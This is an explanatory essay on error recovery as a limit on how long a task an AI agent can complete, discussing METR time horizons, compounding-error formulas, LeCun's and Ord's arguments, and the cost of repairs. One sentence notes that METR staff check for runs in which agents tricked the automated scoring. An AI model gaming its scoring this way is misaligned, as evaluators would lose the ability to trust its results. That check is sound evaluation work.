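# Error recovery and self-correction as a threshold for how long a task an AI agent can complete

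## The argument and the measure of task length

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task one action at a time. The tasks that agents can finish have grown longer year by year. One account explains what still limits agents, and how quickly that limit might lift, in terms of error recovery, which is an agent's ability to notice its mistakes and repair the damage in time.

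Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a new discharge policy raised the number of patients who came back within a month. It gives an agent ten years of admissions records from four databases, a job that might take a skilled analyst two working days. The agent starts by merging the databases. Two of them write dates with the month first and two with the day first, but the agent reads every date as month first. A date such as 25 April is then invalid, because there is no month 25, and the software drops the row without an error. About three-fifths of the records from the two day-first databases are lost. Many of the rest are kept with the wrong date, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. The agent then defines readmission sensibly, picks a reasonable statistical model and writes a clear report, but the answer is worthless because the data are wrong. Counting the rows after the merge would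 have exposed the mistake when it would have taken a minute to fix.

A step is one action or decision in a task that can be right or wrong. The bad merge was a single step among perhaps two hundred, and it became an unrecovered error, one that nobody ever repairs and that makes the final result wrong. The argument about long tasks generalises from cases like this:

1. Errors compound. Each extra step is another chance to go wrong, so the chance of a flawless run shrinks as the task gets longer.
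2. An agent that cannot repair its errors will therefore fail on long tasks, however good it is at single steps.
3. An agent that reliably notices and repairs its errors escapes this limit, because a mistake then costs it some time and no longer costs it the task.
4. The ability to repair errors arrives within a short span of AI progress.

Therefore the length of task that agents can finish will rise very fast once that ability arrives.

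If a single bad step can ruin a whole task, the claim that errors compound is close to arithmetic. The conclusion also depends heavily on a forecast of how soon agents will be able to repair their errors. If agents got only slightly better at repair with each generation of models, task length could still rise sharply, but only if small gains in repair produced large gains in length, which would need a separate argument.

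Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a looser version of the argument in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He was explaining why his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had expected superhuman AI so soon. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year of automating coding. When the two began drafting it in 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for roughly that kind of AI was 2027. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, meaning steady progress on work with very many steps. He also thought developers had not yet scaled up training for that skill, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough.

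Lifland then explained what the skill includes. "Maybe one of the biggest things", he said, is noticing and correcting mistakes reliably. He also listed breaking a problem down, telling whether one is making progress and switching to a different approach. The emphasis on error correction therefore comes from Lifland's tentative explanation of the term. An agent could learn to catch its own mistakes and still stall for weeks on a project because it cannot tell that it isn't making progress. The AI Futures Project also keeps changing its forecast dates. In November 2026 thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported a new update from the group and disagreed with it, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under half.

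Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, remarked in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that agents seem to have more trouble "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with the skills that single steps require. METR also reported that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but so would long tasks containing more hard steps or requiring rarer knowledge.

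### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements.

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average (for two hours and eight hours, it is four hours rather than five). Because these people are new to each project, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task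 as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Excluding work that can be divided this way suits the argument about errors, because it selects for tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

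Each agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Software scores the results, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula. Two numbers describe each agent: h, which is the 50% horizon itself, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is

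h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 50% the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h. At 80% it returns h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours thus has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, and fifteen minutes if β is 0.5. Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR about common misreadings, points out that, oddly, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on tasks it usually fails.

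A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. It is most commonly misread as meaning that an agent can work alone for four hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would write in several passes, and they look fewer things up.

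Errors compound over the agent's steps, but the horizon is measured in human minutes. An agent that learns to do the same job in half as many steps will have a longer horizon even if its per-step error rate (the chance that a given step goes wrong) stays the same and it gets no better at fixing its mistakes. A rising horizon is therefore compatible with the error-recovery explanation but is not specific evidence for it.

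METR's data on GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, does not fit well with the idea that agents fail because random slips accumulate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result about 3% of the time, but the actual share was about two-thirds. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent cannot do. Errors may still compound, since a task may contain a trap that catches the agent on every attempt, as the mixed date formats might. But a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to how often an agent slips at random.

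### The readings up to November 2026

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR made that estimate before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The highest estimate was about 14 hours by the time Lifland recorded his interview. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

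A shortage of long tasks limits the measure. If an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, very few failures remain from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Measured human times are also scarce. METR (2026), in its January release of the current suite, acknowledged that it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how such uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons change more. Counting the failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

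METR responded to the shortage on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty, et al., 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

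That split matters for error recovery because coding tasks often come with a verifier, meaning anything outside the agent's own judgement that shows whether work is right, such as a test suite. A failed test alerts the agent to a mistake it might have missed. An agent designing an evaluation gets no such signal, so good results on checkable work may overstate how well an agent catches its own errors.

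Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this sort to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's chart shows roughly four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate.

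Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam grants that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, but dividing four hours by ten still leaves 24 minutes, more than either company's figure. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and the models both differ, but I see no way to read it as showing that METR's horizons apply unchanged to ordinary research work.

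### What people mean by a threshold

People call error recovery a threshold in at least three senses, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strictest kind of threshold is a critical value, a point at which behaviour changes in kind. An epidemic has one: it grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and otherwise dies out. Lifland's AXRP interview gives another example, though it concerns the speed of AI research rather than error repair. In his group's model, each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by M orders of magnitude, and the next tenfold gain requires β orders of magnitude of accumulated research (a different β from METR's). Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β, and otherwise does not. Error recovery would have a critical value if attempted repairs introduced new mistakes. Errors would multiply if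 each repair introduced more than one new mistake on average, and die out if it introduced fewer.

A different claim is that growth will be steep but smooth. Lifland's forecasts give weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less input than the one before. His original model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth and 45% to exponential growth, while the newer one gives about 90% to superexponential growth. In the superexponential version of the original model, each doubling takes 0.9 times the input of the previous one, so the tenth takes about 39% of the input of the first. With a ratio of 0.99, it would take 91%, and the growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential. He thinks horizons must eventually become infinite, because an AI better than people at everything would outperform them at every task length, but he expects that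 "it won't be fully sudden". On this view, there is no threshold of error recovery at which the pattern of growth changes.

The evidence so far gives this limited support. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fits much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Lifland also expects the success curve to flatten as agents get better at long tasks, but concedes that this does not seem to be happening yet. A sudden rise in the horizon may even come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold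 increases.

Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as the researcher writing for METR notes, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to check for. An agent that improved steadily from 90% to 98% on such a task would seem to its users to have become useful suddenly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a widely used index of AI capabilities. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If a later model does meet it, demand for that model could rise sharply without any jump in the length of task it can finish, so the rise in demand would not support the argument's conclusion. The size of the model's gain in score would not show how much more able it had become either. Lewis (2026),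 in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like the degree Celsius.

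## How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps and every one of them must be right. Let e be the per-step error rate. The agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − e. If it is just as likely to slip on the second step, however the first one went, it gets both right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). Carrying on to the last step gives

P(success) = (1 − e)^n.

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The hospital analysis had about 200 steps, so this agent would finish it correctly in about 13% of attempts.

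| Per-step error rate | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

The length in the last column is roughly 0.69 divided by e, so halving the error rate doubles it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew the optimistic conclusion that tiny gains in accuracy add a lot of length when accuracy is already high. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% accuracy per step adds about eight steps to the length an agent finishes half the time, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds almost 350. For that length to double from one step to two, four, eight and sixteen, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. A chart of the agent's accuracy would make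 progress seem to be slowing, even though its length kept doubling.

Task length can therefore rise sharply without any improvement in error recovery. The formula has no critical value, though, because each halving of a small error rate multiplies task length by about the same factor. Sinha and colleagues describe a threshold of accuracy beyond which small gains in accuracy greatly increase task length, but the threshold appears only because a plot of length against accuracy looks flat and then steep.

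### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, made the formula famous. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he used it to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each token as input for the next. LeCun pictured all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

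In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun called this accumulation of errors "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had said in a 2023 thread that training can reduce e, the probability of an error at each token, but can never remove the problem. The thread is reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs are bound to err"). He was still making this argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

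The best-known reply is that models correct themselves. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing will often write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which cannot happen if errors only accumulate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this objection to the essayist Gwern. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that treating errors as independent was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

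One of LeCun's defenders in the forum discussion had a better version of the argument. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but its own mistakes are often ones that people don't make. In the middle of a chess game, it might say that White has lost a queen that is still on the board, then treat the loss as a fact and play moves that make even less sense. On this account, errors build up because the model learns by imitation, and writing one token at a time is incidental. A model that had seen plenty of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would stay on course. The defender doubted that anyone could ever assemble enough such examples, but in a longer copy of the discussion he allowed for exceptions. He thought grammar would probably never break down, however long the text, because the internet is full of small grammatical mistakes followed by correct sentences.

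If that is right, a model learns from examples how to recover from its mistakes, and it may learn this for some kinds of mistake long before others. Developers have since found a source of examples that the defender's estimate left out, which is reinforcement learning. In this training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, so it works on text that contains its own errors.

LeCun's algebra is correct, but it guarantees failure only as length approaches infinity. At any fixed length, a small enough error rate e makes failure unlikely, and the formula doesn't limit how small e can be. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. Under these assumptions, half of all outputs have gone wrong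 after about 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and after about 700 at 0.1%. Miranda hypothesizes that a system that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each step, particularly when it works with a verifier. He proposes testing this model against the three assumptions but reports no results.

### Ord's half-life

In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. An agent's success rate then declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays, and the agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

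Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do a two-day task. The model also implies that agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 90% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 90% of the time, is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of a given length arrives about four years after one that succeeds half the time.

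Ord tested the constant-hazard model by comparing horizons at different success rates. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon 19 minutes, and Ord judged the gap to be within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six models and found that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He had not run a formal comparison, and he asked for one.

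It is hard to learn much from that ratio, because METR's formula gives exactly 0.25 when β is 1, and the two curves are close together near the 50% point. They separate on long tasks. At eight times the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.4%, while METR's curve with a β of 1 gives 11%. METR had few tasks that long for any strong model. Ord himself accepted in February 2026, after a new analysis of the data, that agents' hazard rates probably fall as tasks go on.

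Ord also reasoned that if success on the whole task requires success on every part, then agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". He called the evidence indirect, but it is weaker than that. An agent that repaired nine of every ten mistakes, at the same rate throughout, would also have a constant hazard, only a tenth as high. So the shape of the curve can't be used to tell whether agents repair their errors. The height of the hazard might be, but only if we also knew how often agents make mistakes, which can't be worked out from success rates alone.

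The shape of the curve affects how fast horizons grow. Ord noted that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, as they would if the hazard were halving every seven months. Cutting the hazard by some factor lengthens every horizon by that factor only when the hazard is constant, though Ord wrote that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. On METR's curve with a β of 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and halving it at every point triples the 50% horizon and multiplies the 80% horizon by 2.25. If agents have a falling hazard, the same cut in their errors lengthens their horizons more than Ord's model predicts.

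### How well the assumptions hold

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost any failure would therefore be a mistake in carrying out the steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They ran 100 such sequences on each of seven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and had the models answer without first reasoning in writing.

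All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its sequences. At a steady 1% error rate per turn, that would have taken until turn 69. Reaching that point by turn 15 takes an average error rate of about 4.5%, so the models made errors more often as the task went on.

Accuracy might fall over a long task because the conversation gets longer, or because models repeat their own mistakes, having been trained to continue the patterns they are shown. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still nearly perfect. With more errors in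 the history, every model that answered without reasoning first got worse, including the largest, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

When one error makes another more likely, errors are not independent, but this doesn't change the formula's result. If any mistake is fatal, the attempt fails at the first one, so only the error rate before that point matters. This self-conditioning does harm when mistakes can be repaired, because an agent that has just made one is more likely to make another while trying to fix it.

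Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. These models had stopped making new mistakes because of old ones, but they had not corrected the old ones. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a model could score perfectly by adding the right number to a wrong total. When told to re-check the whole sum at every turn, the reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Gemma3 models did better at first, but ran out of room for text sooner because the checks took up so much of it.

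The same paper has strong evidence that e can become very small. Sinha and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 many words at once, had them look up a number for each word and add the numbers, and measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. It was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If every lookup and addition has to be right, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. The list could also in principle be split up, so METR would not count adding it as a long task. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop.

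Errors can also depend on each other in a way that raises the success rate. Suppose that an agent makes no errors in half of its attempts and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, perhaps because it chose a clumsy approach at the outset. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 100 steps without error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. The same thing happens across tasks of unequal difficulty, as Ord pointed out. An agent might have a half-life of one hour on one kind of task and four hours on another. On four-hour tasks split evenly between the two kinds, it succeeds 28% of the time. On eight-hour tasks it succeeds 13% of the time, rather than the 8% that a constant hazard would give, because most of the remaining successes come from the easier kind. The hazard for the mix appears to fall with length even though it is constant for each kind of task.

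The remaining assumption, that every step is essential, is false for nearly all real work. In the hospital analysis, the bad merge ruined the result, but a clumsy chart title would not have. The formula still works if e is the rate of fatal errors only. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and one in ten of those errors is fatal, its 50% length is nearly 700 steps instead of 69.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* goes further, dividing an output into a few key tokens, which carry the overall thread and have a relatively high error rate, and a large majority that are almost always right. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance that the whole is correct is about

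(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with an error rate of 2% and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The whole output is correct 66% of the time, the same as if every token had the average error rate. If the output becomes ten times as long, the success rate falls below 2% with a uniform error rate, but is still about 40% if the number of key tokens only doubles.

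How quickly errors add up therefore depends on whether the number of decisions that matter grows more slowly than the task. The paper assumes it does for text. Another commenter in the LeCun discussion thought the same of long documents, which tend to divide into sections that depend less and less on what came before. This may be less true of agents' work, particularly METR's tasks, which people cannot divide up. For example, a second day of data analysis probably contains about as many consequential choices as the first.

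### Slips and missing skills

So far an error has meant a slip, a step that the agent usually gets right but got wrong this time. The hazard rate can also be explained without chance slips. For example, in a large pool of subtasks from some line of work, such as parsing a file format or setting up a database, the agent might be able to do 98% and unable to do the other 2% at all. A long task draws more subtasks from the pool than a short one, so it is more likely to include one the agent cannot do. The agent's success rate over tasks with m subtasks is 0.98^m, which falls to about half at 34 subtasks.

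This is the same formula, so METR's curves and Ord's fit are consistent with either reading. The two readings have different consequences, however. If the agent's problem is slips, a second try at the failed step may succeed. A step that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds 99% of the time with two tries and 99.9% with three, provided that the agent notices each failure. If the agent lacks the skill, the second try fails like the first. Noticing the failure still helps, since the agent can look for another way, read the documentation or tell somebody that it is stuck. But the horizon would then lengthen mainly because training had covered more of the pool, and there is no obvious reason for that to happen suddenly.

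Repeated runs of one task can help distinguish random slips from missing skills, because an agent that slips at random will succeed on some attempts, while one that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. By that test, missing skills may explain why GPT-5 failed all six attempts at a third of roughly two-hour tasks. Running it six times on each task of that length, and always picking out a correct result when there was one, would have raised its success rate only from about a half to about two-thirds.

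Six attempts are too few to distinguish tasks an agent cannot do from tasks it rarely completes. An agent with a 10% success rate on a task will fail six times in a row slightly more than half the time. Fifty attempts would be enough in most such cases, because the chance of fifty straight failures at that success rate is about 0.5%.

More attempts would not always show whether an agent lacks a skill or just failed to check its work. The agent that merged the hospital records may misread the dates on every attempt, which looks like a missing skill, even though it could fix the problem if it checked the row count. To tell the two apart, a tester can give the agent the failed step on its own, or add the missing check and run the task again. Sinha and colleagues did something like the first. They tested lookup and addition separately and found that models were nearly perfect at each, so they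 could conclude that the failures came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

By a rough estimate, perfect recovery from slips would have raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from two hours and 17 minutes to a little under four hours, which is less than one doubling. The estimate assumes that every task GPT-5 always failed was beyond its skills, and that it could have learned to repair every slip on the rest. It would then have succeeded on about two-thirds of tasks of around two hours, and the estimate assumes that success would have kept falling at a constant rate with task length. The gain would be larger if many of the consistent failures were traps like the date formats, which an agent with better checking habits would avoid. METR's published pass rates do not show how many were.

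## What recovery does to the length an agent can reach

An agent that repairs some of its mistakes gets further than (1 − e)^n allows. Let r be the recovery probability, the chance that the agent both notices an error and repairs it before it ruins the task. A step then does lasting harm only if it goes wrong, with probability e, and the agent fails to repair it, with probability 1 − r. The hazard rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r), so

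P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n,

and the length at which half of attempts succeed is about 0.69 / (e(1 − r)) steps. For an agent that errs on 1% of its steps:

| Recovery probability | Unrecovered errors per 10,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 69 steps | 13% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 138 steps | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 693 steps | 82% |
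| 0.99 | 1 | 6,930 steps | 98% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 69,300 steps | 99.8% |

Raising r, the share of errors the agent repairs, from 0 to 0.09 lengthens the tasks it can complete by about 10%. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99, which is also nine percentage points, lengthens them tenfold. A chart of task length against r would look flat and then steep, like one of length against accuracy, but it would have no jump. Halving the share of unrepaired errors doubles the length, whether that share falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%.

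In this formula, halving the per-step error rate has exactly the same effect as halving the share of errors that go unrepaired. Recovery adds very little when an agent repairs few of its errors. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps, which would lengthen the tasks it could complete by less than a quarter.

### Growth over time

Whether better recovery produces explosive growth in task length depends on how r changes from year to year. The table compares three agents that each start with a 1% error rate and repair half their errors (r = 0.5). The first agent's unrepaired share halves every year. The second agent's r rises by ten percentage points a year. The third agent's r rises at the same rate but stops at 0.8.

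| Year | Unrepaired share halves yearly | r rises ten points a year | r stalls at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 steps | 138 steps | 138 steps |
| 1 | 277 | 173 | 173 |
| 2 | 554 | 231 | 231 |
| 3 | 1,109 | 346 | 346 |
| 4 | 2,218 | 693 | 346 |
| 5 | 4,436 | no limit | 346 |

If the rate of unrecovered errors halves at regular intervals, the length of task an agent can complete grows exponentially. If the recovery rate instead rises in a straight line to 100%, the length grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, and becomes infinite on a fixed date. The second agent is still behind for most of the five years. A year before its length becomes infinite, it can complete tasks less than a third as long as the first agent can, so early measurements would suggest it was improving more slowly.

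For r to rise in a straight line all the way to 1, the last errors would have to be as easy to repair as the first. They are more likely to be ones that leave no visible trace or do their damage at once. If 5% of an agent's errors are like that, r cannot exceed 0.95, and recovery can lengthen its tasks at most twentyfold. Any further growth would have to come from making fewer errors. A straight-line rise in r also produces a hyperbolic curve, which METR found to fit its data on models up to March 2025 much worse than a plain exponential.

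Recovery could speed up growth without any of this. If the error rate and the unrepaired share of errors each halve every 14 months, length doubles every seven months. If developers had been reducing only the error rate and then began reducing the unrepaired share at the same pace, the doubling time would drop from 14 months to seven and stay there. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend upwards once and then run straight again. By contrast, a single large improvement, from repairing 50% of errors to repairing 95%, lets a model do tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could, but its successors need not improve any faster than before.

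### Repair as a race against damage

After an error, the agent has some chance at each further step of fixing it, and some chance of acting on it in a way that cannot be undone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still repair) or failed. In their example, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3% at each step, and a contaminated run fails with probability 5% at each step. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and about half of those contain an error. If it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities to illustrate the model and did not measure them.

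The recovery probability r follows from the race. If s is the chance of repair at each step and b the chance of irreparable damage, then

r = s / (s + b).

If an agent that has made an error has a 25% chance per step of recovering and a 5% chance of failing permanently, it recovers five times out of six, so r is about 0.83. The hazard e(1 − r) is then 0.5% per step, and the simple formula gives a 61% chance of surviving 100 steps, in line with the three-state model.

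Faster detection has diminishing value. Doubling the chance of repair from 25% to 50% a step raises r from 0.83 to 0.91. Even an agent that tries to repair every error at the first opportunity would fail on 5% of them, because damage has a 5% chance of coming first. After that point the agent gains only by slowing the damage, for instance by working on a copy of the database or asking a person before it sends an email. Whether it can do so depends partly on the task and the permissions people give it, which a better model does not change by itself.

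### When repairs go wrong

The formulas so far leave out the work of repairing an error. If the agent in the hospital analysis notices the bad merge only while writing the report, it has to redo the merge, the model and the report, and it can make another mistake in any of those steps.

Suppose each error costs L steps of rework, and rework steps go wrong as often as any others. A task with N useful steps produces eN errors, and repairing them takes eL × N steps. Those steps produce errors of their own, which take another (eL)² × N steps to repair, and so on. If the agent repairs everything in the end, its total work is

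N × (1 + eL + (eL)² + (eL)³ + …) = N / (1 − eL),

as long as eL is below 1. The product eL is the average number of new errors that a repair introduces. When it reaches 1, the expected work is infinite, so this is a true critical value, like the one in an epidemic.

An agent that also leaves some errors unrepaired needs one more equation. Let u be the chance that a useful step, together with all the rework it sets off, leaves no unrecovered error. Either the step is right, or it goes wrong and the agent notices and then gets through all L steps of rework, each of which has the same chance u:

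u = (1 − e) + e × r × u^L.

If the equation has two solutions, the smaller one is correct. The chance of completing a task with N useful steps is u^N. The results below are for an error rate of 1%.

| Rework per error (L) | New errors per repair (eL) | Total work if the agent repairs everything | 50% length at r = 0.9 | 50% length at r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | N | 693 steps | 6,930 steps |
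| 20 | 0.2 | 1.25 N | 570 | 5,560 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 N | 394 | 3,520 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 N | 207 | 951 |
| 100 | 1 | no finite average | 176 | 510 |
| 200 | 2 | no finite average | 83 | 86 |

If repairs take no steps, an agent that goes from repairing 90% of its errors to repairing 99% can do tasks ten times as long. If each repair takes 90 steps, the same improvement lengthens tasks less than fivefold, and if each takes 200, it barely lengthens them. At 200 steps per repair, even an agent that noticed every error would reach only about 86 useful steps, against 69 for an agent that never repaired anything. To escape the limit on length, an agent therefore has to repair its mistakes in few steps as well as notice them. The argument's third premise assumes that noticing them is enough.

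For an agent that notices every error, the change at the critical value is as dramatic as argued. At L = 110, about 18% of errors set off a chain of repairs that never ends, and half of all tasks get stuck in one by about 390 useful steps. At L = 101, half get stuck by about 3,500 useful steps. At L = 99, every chain ends, so there is no limit on task length, although the agent does a hundred times as much work as the task requires.

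Real agents would show a more gradual change. The two right-hand columns of the table fall steadily as L passes 100, because an agent that misses even 1% of its errors eventually fails on one of those. Limits on time and cost also soften the change. Someone willing to pay for three times the necessary work will be satisfied once eL is below about two-thirds, and will see no abrupt change at eL = 1. So the critical value is sharp only for an agent with perfect detection and unlimited time, though a real agent near it would still gain unusually much from a small improvement. With L at 100, the average amount of work is infinite at a 1% error rate, ten times the necessary work at 0.9%, and twice the necessary work at 0.5%.

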